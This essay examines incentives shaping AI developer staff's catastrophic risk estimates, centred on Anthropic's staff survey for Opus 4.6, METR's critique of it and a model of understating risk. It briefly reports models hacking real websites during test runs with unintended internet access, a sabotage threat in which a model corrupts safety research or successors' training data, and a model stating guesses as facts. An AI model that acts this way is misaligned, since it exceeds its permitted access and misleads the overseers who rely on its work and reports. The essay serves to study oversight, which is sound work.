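# Incentives facing staff who report catastrophic risk estimates inside AI developers

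## What counts as a calibrated estimate of catastrophic risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic and OpenAI, ask some of their employees how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe. Managers use the answers to decide whether to keep training a model, how closely to guard it and when to release it. Some employees also volunteer estimates in public. Their employers face pressure from investors to build fast, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and employees may gain or lose by giving a low estimate, a high one or none at all. It is hard to judge whether incentives distort these estimates without knowing what an honest and accurate one would look like.

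"Catastrophic risk" loosely means the chance of very large harm from an AI system, but sources define it differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for harms "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. Other sources do set such a minimum, so a risk estimate means little without the definition it uses.

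### The four parts of an estimate

A usable risk estimate includes an event, a time span, a condition and a probability. "There is a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100 if governments add no new rules" has all four, whereas "AI risk is about 3%" has only the probability. Changing the event, the span or the condition should change the number, even when the speaker's beliefs stay the same.

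An estimate of catastrophic risk depends on which event it covers. People in the industry use p(doom) for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios reported that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The same person can consistently put extinction at 3% and the wider event at 15%. The estimate depends just as much on the time span. Someone who expects a constant 1% chance each year should estimate about 10% for the next decade and about 52% for the years up to 2100.

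When people state a risk estimate, they most often leave out the condition it assumes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts on the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% probability of causing such harm if the world carried on as usual. When they assumed pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

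It is hard to say what business as usual means for AI, as a reader noted in a comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. One can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies normally make their systems more controllable as part of building a product people will buy. One employee may therefore say 2%, assuming the safety team succeeds, while a colleague says 20%, assuming it fails, though the two may agree about everything else.

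Wording and the choice of respondents also affect the estimates. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no end date. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the question. The gap can't be attributed simply to a difference of opinion, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

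### Three kinds of estimate that staff give

Employees of AI developers produce three quite different things that outsiders tend to lump together.

A personal probability of catastrophe covers every developer's AI systems, including those that nobody has built yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

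A verbal grade describes the risk from one company's present models in words. Developers publish these grades in risk reports, which set out and defend the company's own assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, graded the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and its summary table gives no percentage.

A threshold judgment is a yes-or-no decision about whether a model has reached a certain level of ability. Developers make these judgments under a safety framework, their published rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The level that triggers stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold. OpenAI sets out two in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new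 routes and needs sufficient safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to count as Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to meet that description.

The yes-or-no form hides a good deal of judgment. Before OpenAI reached a yes on Astra, it had said that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities, which is neither a yes nor a no. Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

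A yes also does not mean that the probability of harm is high. OpenAI judged in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The framework determines what the company must do after a yes, and frameworks change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

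Estimates of the risk from present and future AI can differ without contradicting each other. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also said that "the risk from present models is low", as Manx Radio reported. A year earlier, he was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, and the review endorsed its risk grade of "very low, but not completely negligible". That grade covers existing models, while his public figure covers whatever anyone builds over the next ten years. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems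 build their own successors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it does. The chance of both is 12%. The same researcher can also put the chance of catastrophe from this year's models at 0.1%.

The two estimates are linked because Anthropic's sabotage grade includes the possibility that a present model raises the probability of a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or its successors' training data. As an example of a very large effect, the *Risk Report* gives a 50% proportional increase, which would raise a later risk of 12% to 18%. A 1% chance of such sabotage would add only 0.06 percentage points to the later risk, so "low" would be a fair grade, but a 30% chance would add 1.8 points and make "low" much harder to defend. A researcher who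 fears a catastrophe in the coming decade therefore has some reason to examine the grade for today's models more closely, though no obligation to raise it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an employee assigns a 10% chance to each of 100 events whose outcomes will become known, such as a model passing a certain hacking test by June or outsiders defeating a new safeguard within a month of launch. The forecasts are well calibrated if about ten of the events happen. If 30 happen, the estimates were too low, and if only one happens, they were too high. The count also varies a little by chance. If the events are independent and each has a true probability of 10%, the standard deviation is three, so any count from four to 16 is unremarkable.

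Calibration alone is a modest achievement, since an employee who knows only that a tenth of such events happen can be calibrated by saying 10% every time. A colleague might forecast the same 100 events by giving 40% to 20 of them and 2.5% to the other 80. If eight of the 20 and two of the 80 happen, the colleague is just as well calibrated and far more useful, because eight of the ten events that happened had been given the higher probability. Forecasters use the term "discrimination" for this ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones.

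The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. For the employee who always says 10%, each of the ten events that happen contributes 0.9² = 0.81, and each of the other 90 contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 9.0, and dividing by the 100 events gives a score of 0.09. The colleague's score is 0.0675.

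None of this arithmetic can test a single forecast of extinction. If someone says in 2026 that there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and people are still here in 2036, the forecast has not been refuted, because it implied a 90% chance of survival. A forecast of 0.1% implied a 99.9% chance, so survival favours it over the 10% forecast by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score either forecast.

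A developer can still check the forecaster on other questions, but skill on those may not carry over to catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does not. They argue that a good record of predicting elections would give no weight to an unsupported prediction that aliens will land within a year, and that ordinary scoring hardly detects errors about very rare events. Questions closer to the daily work of AI developers are more promising but mostly untested. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports discussions from a workshop on risk modelling, leaves open whether superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, can usefully estimate how much a language model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

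Strictly speaking, nobody can show that an estimate of extinction risk is calibrated. A developer can reasonably ask for a number with a stated event, time span and condition, from people whose forecasts on related questions have proved reliable. Those people must also report what they believe, and their incentives can affect whether they do.

### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that even this expects too much of the estimates. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but AI has caused no extinctions to count, and the proposed stand-ins, such as the extinction of animal species, are no guide to whether anyone will lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to deduce the probability from a trusted model. That works for asteroids, where physics links the frequency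 of small impacts to that of large ones, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, and experts' estimates differ widely.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The upper-quartile estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such numbers give vague fears a false precision, and that governments should not restrict anyone's freedom based on them.

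A decision to release a model implies a judgment about the probability of catastrophe, even if no one writes it down. Let *B* be the benefit of the release, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *p* the probability that the release causes one. The benefit outweighs the expected loss only if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* must be less than *B*/*L*. To justify release on this basis, a company that considers the catastrophe 10,000 times larger than the benefit must believe that *p* is below one in 10,000. Anthropic makes this kind of judgment in the *Risk Report*, which says that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Its policy requires it to explain in each such report whether the benefits justify the risks.

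The inequality gives only an upper limit on *p*, and people will also disagree about *B* and *L*. It applies even to those who would rather not use numbers. One commenter told Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty affects their own position too, since their claim that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk is itself an estimate. Legislators are in the same position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm but held that the state still needs to develop rules.

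The objection is strongest against a government that treats a survey average as a measurement. Much of it rests on what a state owes to citizens whose freedom it limits, and that argument does not apply to a company deciding about its own product. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies. Their point about checking still applies inside a company, because if no outcome will ever show that an estimate is wrong, nothing outside the company will correct it.

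Breaking the question into smaller ones partly helps. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate separate quantities, such as how often attackers try and how likely they are to succeed at each step. To curb overconfidence, the experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them, and then the organisers combine the results. Some of these quantities can, in principle, be checked against evidence.

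### Who makes the estimates and who uses them

Several groups inside a developer supply the judgments. Evaluation staff test what a model can do. Alignment researchers look for signs that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Preparedness staff, as OpenAI calls them, study and forecast severe risks. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI had them report regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Governance staff write the developer's framework and track whether the company follows it.

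The people who use these estimates are more senior than the staff who produce them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether to approve the report, whether its assessment is adequate, and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead. The board of directors and the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after it is approved. Regulators also have an interest because, according to GovAI, frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

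At each of these steps, an estimate can differ from what its author believes. Understatement means reporting a lower probability than one believes, and overstatement means reporting a higher one. Verbal grades and threshold judgments can be misstated in the same way, as when someone who privately thinks the risk is "moderate" signs off on "low", or when "we cannot rule it out" becomes "no". An employee who believes the risk is 1% and reports 1% may be badly wrong, but that is honest error, not understatement. Incentives may still have influenced the belief itself, or who got the job.

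The distortion that is hardest to detect comes from staff who don't answer. If five employees privately believe the risk is 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 30%, their average estimate is 11.6%. If the two most worried decline to answer, the average falls to 2.7%, even though all the remaining answers are honest.

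## How do AI developers collect risk estimates from their staff?

Outsiders can rarely trace an employee's risk estimate to the company's published conclusion. The best-documented case is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. To decide whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on 16 employees' answers to a questionnaire. It published their first answers, the count after it spoke to some of them again, and the risk level it drew from the result. An outside organisation later saw the questionnaire and criticised it in detail.

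### Why Anthropic turned to a survey

Under the policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worried that such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing risk could not keep up.

Anthropic had built tests to rule this ability out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the job. By February most of the tests were no longer useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the report on abilities and safety tests published with the model, gives the scores. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.612, and any score below 0.6 would have ruled the ability out. On another task, its best result was to make low-level code 427 times faster, using experimental scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work).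 With the standard scaffolding, its best result was 190 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster.

Passing these tests did not prove that the model could replace a researcher, since the job includes long, loosely defined projects that short tasks do not capture. Anthropic could no longer use the tests as evidence that the model fell short, but it also had no good evidence that the model could do the job. It looked at how its engineers used Opus 4.6 and found many real tasks that the model failed but that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. However, it wrote that its decision rested primarily on the staff survey.

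### The question and the answers

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. A yes meant that the employee thought this was more than 50% likely. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of the company's models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. It also acknowledged that people who seldom use a model may not know what it can do. Anthropic did not decide in advance how many yeses would count as crossing the threshold, but it expected a model that had crossed it to get many of them, from most parts of the company.

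Eleven employees thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted only the last five. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their view. For instance, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been judging an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 of 16.

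The system card describes this sequence and calls the case that the model did not meet the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". In its February risk report, Anthropic gave only the final result, that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". The risk report did not mention that nearly a third of the staff surveyed had first answered that the model met the threshold.

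The 16 employees surveyed judged whether a model could do an entry-level job, and none gave a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic inferred from their answers that the model could not automate all of AI research, treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, and concluded that a catastrophe by this route was very unlikely. Each step may be sound, but the employees assessed only the initial premise.

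A yes would have had fairly minor consequences for Anthropic. For a model over the threshold, the company's policy required a certain standard of security and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 already met the security standard. Because Anthropic was unsure whether the model was over the threshold, it had also chosen to prepare a report on the risk of sabotage, which served as the written case. Any pressure on the five to change their answers was therefore probably weaker than it would have been if a yes had stopped the release.

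### METR's objections

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the risk report and published its findings in May 2026. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review and a summary of the conversations with the five employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk.

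One of METR's main complaints concerns the answer options. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would therefore have reported that nobody thought the threshold was met whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 1% or at 40%. A 40% chance that a model is about to become a substitute researcher hardly supports a grade of "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write down any percentage.

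METR also thought that the wording might have nudged people towards answering no. The form's title referred to ASL-4, the stronger set of safeguards at stake, and an opening line in bold said that the survey was a main input to "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR accepted that telling staff the survey's purpose was not improper, and it classed the wording as a minor issue. Nobody gave a neutrally worded version of the form to a second group, so the size of any effect is unknown.

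METR considered the follow-up another minor issue. An employee may find it harder to stand by an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR wrote that it had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the messages and so could not rule pressure out.

The sample was also small. Even if the final count of 0 of 16 was right and Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, up to about 17% of its technical staff could have held the opposite view, because a random group of 16 would miss a minority of that size about 5% of the time. Anthropic did not pick at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

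METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff overrate AI in the same way, too many of them will answer yes. This objection therefore makes the survey less reliable but doesn't suggest that it understated the risk.

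Only one of METR's objections was that Anthropic had misstated the result. One of the five employees never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic counted the answer as a no, telling METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It prepared two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends reading the first version, which lists the miscount as a significant issue.

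Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. A model might greatly accelerate AI progress without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running and analysing every experiment while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also not explicitly argued that automation would become dangerous in AI research sooner than in, say, biology.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report. It was persuaded by its own testing and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. The grade was probably right, but METR's agreement does little to show that the survey justified it.

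### How selective follow-up lowers a count

Asking people again can correct real mistakes. However, if a company goes back only to those who gave the alarming answer, the number of alarming answers can fall but not rise, even if nobody applies pressure.

In a hypothetical survey of 16 employees, five believe a model meets a threshold and 11 do not. Two of the five misread the form and answer no, and two of the 11 misread it and answer yes. These errors cancel, so the form shows the correct total of five yeses. A manager then speaks to the five people who answered yes, and the two who did so by mistake switch to no. The manager never contacts the two believers who answered no by mistake, so the count falls to three, two below the correct total, even though every conversation was honest and every correction was accurate.

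The general case is a little more favourable to Anthropic. Let *Y* be the number of employees who really believe yes, *N* the number who really believe no, and *e* the share of each group that answers wrongly. Suppose also that a follow-up conversation catches every mistake and creates none. On average:

First count = *Y*(1 − *e*) + *N* *e*

Count after re-asking only the yeses = *Y*(1 − *e*)

Count after re-asking everyone = *Y*

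Suppose a company has *N* employees, *Y* of them believe yes, and a share *e* of each group answers the form wrongly. The first count is off by (*N* − 2*Y*)*e*. When few people believe yes, it is too high, because the large group of noes produces more mistaken answers than the small group of yeses. Following up only with those who answered yes removes the mistaken yeses but not the mistaken noes, so the selective count is always too low, by *Ye*. In a company of 100 where ten people believe yes and a tenth of each group answers wrongly, the form shows 18 yeses and the selective follow-up reduces that to nine. The selective count is closer to the truth than the first count when fewer than a third of employees believe yes, and further from it when more than a third do.

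Anthropic may well have been in the favourable position, since the inconsistent answers suggest that at least some of its five yeses were mistakes. But the company did not report a similar check of the 11 noes, which might have found someone who answered "unlikely" while reporting a huge productivity gain. Productivity estimates in the survey ran from 30% to 700%, so such a person could have existed. Contacting everyone whose answers clashed, whether they had answered yes or no, would have taken a few more messages and removed the bias.

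If the conversations also persuade a sincere believer to back down, the count falls further. Whether employees have reason to back down depends on what they stand to gain or lose, such as pay and promotion.

### Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Two months later Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and did not follow up with anyone. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports the results.

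| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it could within three months | 3 (likely) | 4 (50% chance) |
| Staff contacted again | The 5 above | None |
| Yeses in the final result | 0 | 5 |

Anthropic added that it suspected the numbers for Mythos Preview would also have fallen after a clarifying conversation, as they had for Opus 4.6. In their first answers, 31% of the staff gave some form of yes for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview, assuming nobody in the second survey is counted in both rows. The samples are too small for the difference to be meaningful, but a good survey should have shown a clear rise for such a large jump in ability. Perhaps employees demand more of a "replacement" as they get used to better models. The final results, 0 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for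 Mythos Preview, differ because Anthropic followed up with only the first group.

The five yeses did not mean that the model had met the threshold, because Anthropic had changed its policy in the meantime and set a much higher one. A model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to dramatically accelerate AI progress, such as by doubling its pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview met neither condition. The main reason it gave was a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Employees' views therefore still influenced the decision, but through one senior person's impression of them. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgment was hard to explain to outsiders.

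Anthropic employees reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI, based on the geometric mean of their answers. Anthropic reasoned that research progress would speed up by less than that because it also depends on computing power. It estimated that the overall speedup was less than twofold, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one staff reported.

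Anthropic's models had also begun to improve faster. The recent trend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic split the data. The company interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Researchers have a motive to take credit for their discoveries, so they may have understated how much AI helped, although no public evidence shows that they did.

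Some employees claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic checked and found the contributions were real but smaller or different than people had first thought. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced "some selection bias". The February survey had the same asymmetry, but here Anthropic pointed it out itself.

Anthropic continued to use staff opinion later in the year, though less often as a simple vote. It included a longer survey about Mythos in the system card for its next model, Opus 4.7. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect Mythos to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher, but they were almost evenly split on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long tasks. The longer survey is more informative than a single yes-or-no question because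 it shows which part of the job staff doubt the model can do.

Anthropic could avoid the question for some models. Its *System Card* (2026) from May reports that the company judged Opus 4.8 to be no more capable than its most capable existing model. It came to a similar view of Opus 5 in July. When a new model is no more capable than one the company has already assessed, the company can largely rely on the earlier assessment, but any mistake in that assessment carries over too.

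Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pushed the frontier. Anthropic still reported their scores on research tasks but no longer used them to decide whether the models had crossed a threshold. It listed ways in which Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers, such as stating guesses as facts and skipping easy checks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the assessment "mostly a vibe check". METR, which also looked at Mythos 5, thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

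By August, Anthropic also had a numerical measure of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Such a measure avoids some of the problems with asking colleagues, but someone still has to decide what score would mean that a model could replace a researcher.

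### The August 2026 grades

On 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report (186 pages). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its risk grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The category covers harm from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

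The incidents had come to light only weeks before. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar, the company told members of Congress that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its model test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to thezvi, a model had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs, which included three incidents in which a model hacked real websites.

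On 24 July, the day after the review began, Anthropic released Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model referred to the company's assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". Three weeks later, the company's grade for misalignment was "low". Anthropic had given the earlier grades without knowing about a directly relevant incident. A staff survey could not have prevented that error, because nobody had noticed the incident. The search that led to the new grade began after a competitor's disclosure, and there is no public evidence that an employee's estimate prompted it.

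According to the report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's arguments supported a risk grade of "very low", but the company chose the new grade of "low" out of caution because uncertainty had grown. Two employees could therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree on the grade, if only one of them adds a margin for what the company may have missed.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company then raised its assessment of the risk that its models could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Again, the grade had been too favourable until Anthropic found the gap.

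In August, Anthropic graded the risk for automated research "low", and Webull reported that Anthropic was less confident in that grade than before. It is hard to tell whether the grade had changed since February, because the February report gave "very low" in its summary table but "low for the time being" elsewhere. rud.is described the August grade as unchanged. Intelligence agencies have long had the same problem with vague probability words.

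Anthropic did publish worse grades, which is evidence that its management doesn't block every unwelcome finding. However, none of the grades was above "low". Management would face a harder test if staff believed that a risk was too high for the company to continue as planned.

### Internal and outside review

Several people can change an estimate before it reaches Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. For Opus 4.6, the Takeoff Intel team wrote up the findings on automated research, and the separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised them.

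The Stress Testing team gives doubters inside the company a formal role that an employee answering a survey does not have. Its members still work for Anthropic, and they depend on evidence that colleagues gather in a hurry. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to fix the software for testing it. It warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. The August risk report also included a review by Claude. According to thezvi, the review shared one of his worries, that a company tends to fix whatever it knows it will measure.

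Outside review began in October 2025 with Bowman and colleagues' pilot report on sabotage, which was published with reviews by Anthropic's own staff and by METR. Anthropic showed the passages it had removed from the public version to its Stress Testing team, to METR and to its technical employees more broadly, and asked the Stress Testing team and METR whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). This check is useful because a company could otherwise hide an embarrassing fact by calling it sensitive. Employees outside the review could also compare the public version with the full one.

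METR's review of the February 2026 report was still a pilot, and Anthropic kept a good deal of control over it. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication and could edit it, mainly to remove sensitive information, though it removed nothing. It also had a general right to veto publication. METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people could have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

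Anthropic did not use the veto even though METR found its evidence inadequate, which is some evidence that the company tolerates criticism. It is weaker evidence about how reviewers behave under such an arrangement, because a reviewer who knows that the company can block a report may soften it in advance. METR shared a list of its disagreements with Anthropic a month before it completed the two versions, and a draft of the review about two weeks before. This gave Anthropic the chance to correct errors and to argue its case. The published review contains no sign that METR backed down from its main objections.

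Outside review was also slow. METR started its review on 6 March, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and published it in May. By then Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A review this late can't affect the release that the survey supported, though it can improve the next survey.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report. According to thezvi, it had not done so for the August report, which covered the most capable models the company had yet built and raised its grade for misalignment. Unlike METR's pilot, a review ordered by the trustees would answer to a body other than the managers who approve the report. The power may still have some effect if managers write more carefully because they expect the trustees might use it, but outsiders can't observe that.

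### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Much less is public about individual employees' estimates at other developers. At OpenAI, staff judgments reach leadership through the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra depends on whether the model breaks into well-defended systems by itself, which people can observe. If it does so repeatedly, any one employee's opinion hardly matters. Anthropic's question about replacing a researcher can't be settled by a similar demonstration, at least until the replacement has happened.

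This advantage applies only when testing shows that a model has a dangerous ability. A model that fails to break into a system may have lacked the right tools, or the tester may have given up too soon. The company therefore still needs human judgment to conclude that a model lacks the ability, and OpenAI's earlier statement that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities reflected this uncertainty. Even when a test does show the ability, someone must judge whether the safeguards are good enough for release. An employee who thought Astra's safeguards were too weak could not have settled the dispute by showing what the model can do.

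Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities and sets lower alert thresholds that a model should reach first. Internal councils then review the company's response plan. An early alert reduces the pressure on any single judgment because staff can report that a model is approaching a critical level without having to say that it has reached it. Someone must still judge how far below the critical level to set the alert, which means forecasting how much a model could improve between rounds of tests.

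## Do pay, promotion and launch dates reward low estimates?

The five Anthropic employees who dropped their first answers about Opus 4.6 may have corrected mistakes, but employees worried about their next performance review could have left the same record. A simple model shows what must be true for an employee to gain by reporting less risk than they believe exists.

### A model of shading

Suppose an employee believes that the probability of a catastrophe is *p* and reports *q*. Misreporting harms the employee by *a*(*q* − *p*)², where *a* measures the severity of that harm, whether it comes from a bad conscience, a colleague who spots the weak argument or a poor forecasting record. Displeasing the people who want to launch harms the employee by a further *bq*, so each extra point of reported risk adds the same harm.

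Total cost = *a*(*q* − *p*)² + *bq*

The cost is lowest where its slope, 2*a*(*q* − *p*) + *b*, equals zero. The best report is therefore

*q* = *p* − *b*/(2*a*)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With *p* = 5%, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.06, the employee takes off three percentage points and reports 2%. If *a* falls to 0.5, the deduction doubles to six points, which is more than the employee's whole belief, and the best report is zero.

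Any displeasure at higher estimates leads an employee to report a lower number than they believe. With the first set of numbers, an employee who takes a tenth of a point off the estimate gains 60 times as much from reduced displeasure as they lose in accuracy penalties, because the penalty for a small inaccuracy is tiny. The full deduction is three percentage points whatever the employee believes. It turns a belief of 30% into a report of 27%, which hardly matters, but it turns any belief of 3% or less into a report of zero. Estimates for present models are mostly small, so even mild pressure can reduce them to zero.

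The result is zero partly because the penalty is squared. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability a forecaster gave to an event that happens approaches zero. If such a penalty also led the employee to report 2% at first, halving *a* would still lower the report, but only to about 1.2%.

For a rare catastrophe, *a* is likely to be small because nobody will be able to score the estimate against an outcome. It then depends on conscience and the risk that someone will find flaws in the argument, so internal critics and outside reviewers such as METR can raise *a* even though they cannot check the outcome.

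The risk to their own lives gives employees only a weak reason to report accurately, because one report rarely decides a launch. Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of killing the employee and an honest report has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping it. Honesty then lowers the employee's risk of death by one in 20,000, which is worth $500 to someone who values their own life at $10 million. Only an employee who also counts the other people at risk has a strong reason to resist even modest pressure to report a low estimate.

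### When readers can correct for the bias

If a manager knows that every employee lowers their risk estimate by three percentage points, the manager can add the points back and read 2% as 5%. A uniform bias therefore does little harm, except that a report of zero shows only that the employee believed the risk was 3% or less.

Suppose half the staff report honestly, half report three points less than they believe, and the manager can't tell who is who. A report of 2% may come from someone who believes 2% or from someone who believes 5%. If the two are equally likely, the manager's best guess is 3.5%, which is 1.5 points too high for the honest employee and 1.5 points too low for the other.

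In Fischer and Verrecchia's 2000 model, which Nguyen (2015) summarises in *Reporting Bias*, a manager reports the firm's earnings to investors who do not know exactly what the manager wants the share price to do, so they cannot fully correct for bias in the report. The report becomes less informative as misreporting gets easier and as investors become less sure of the manager's aims. Staff at an AI developer probably differ a good deal in their aims. One may have sold some shares and plan to leave, while another may hope to lead the team whose product is waiting for approval.

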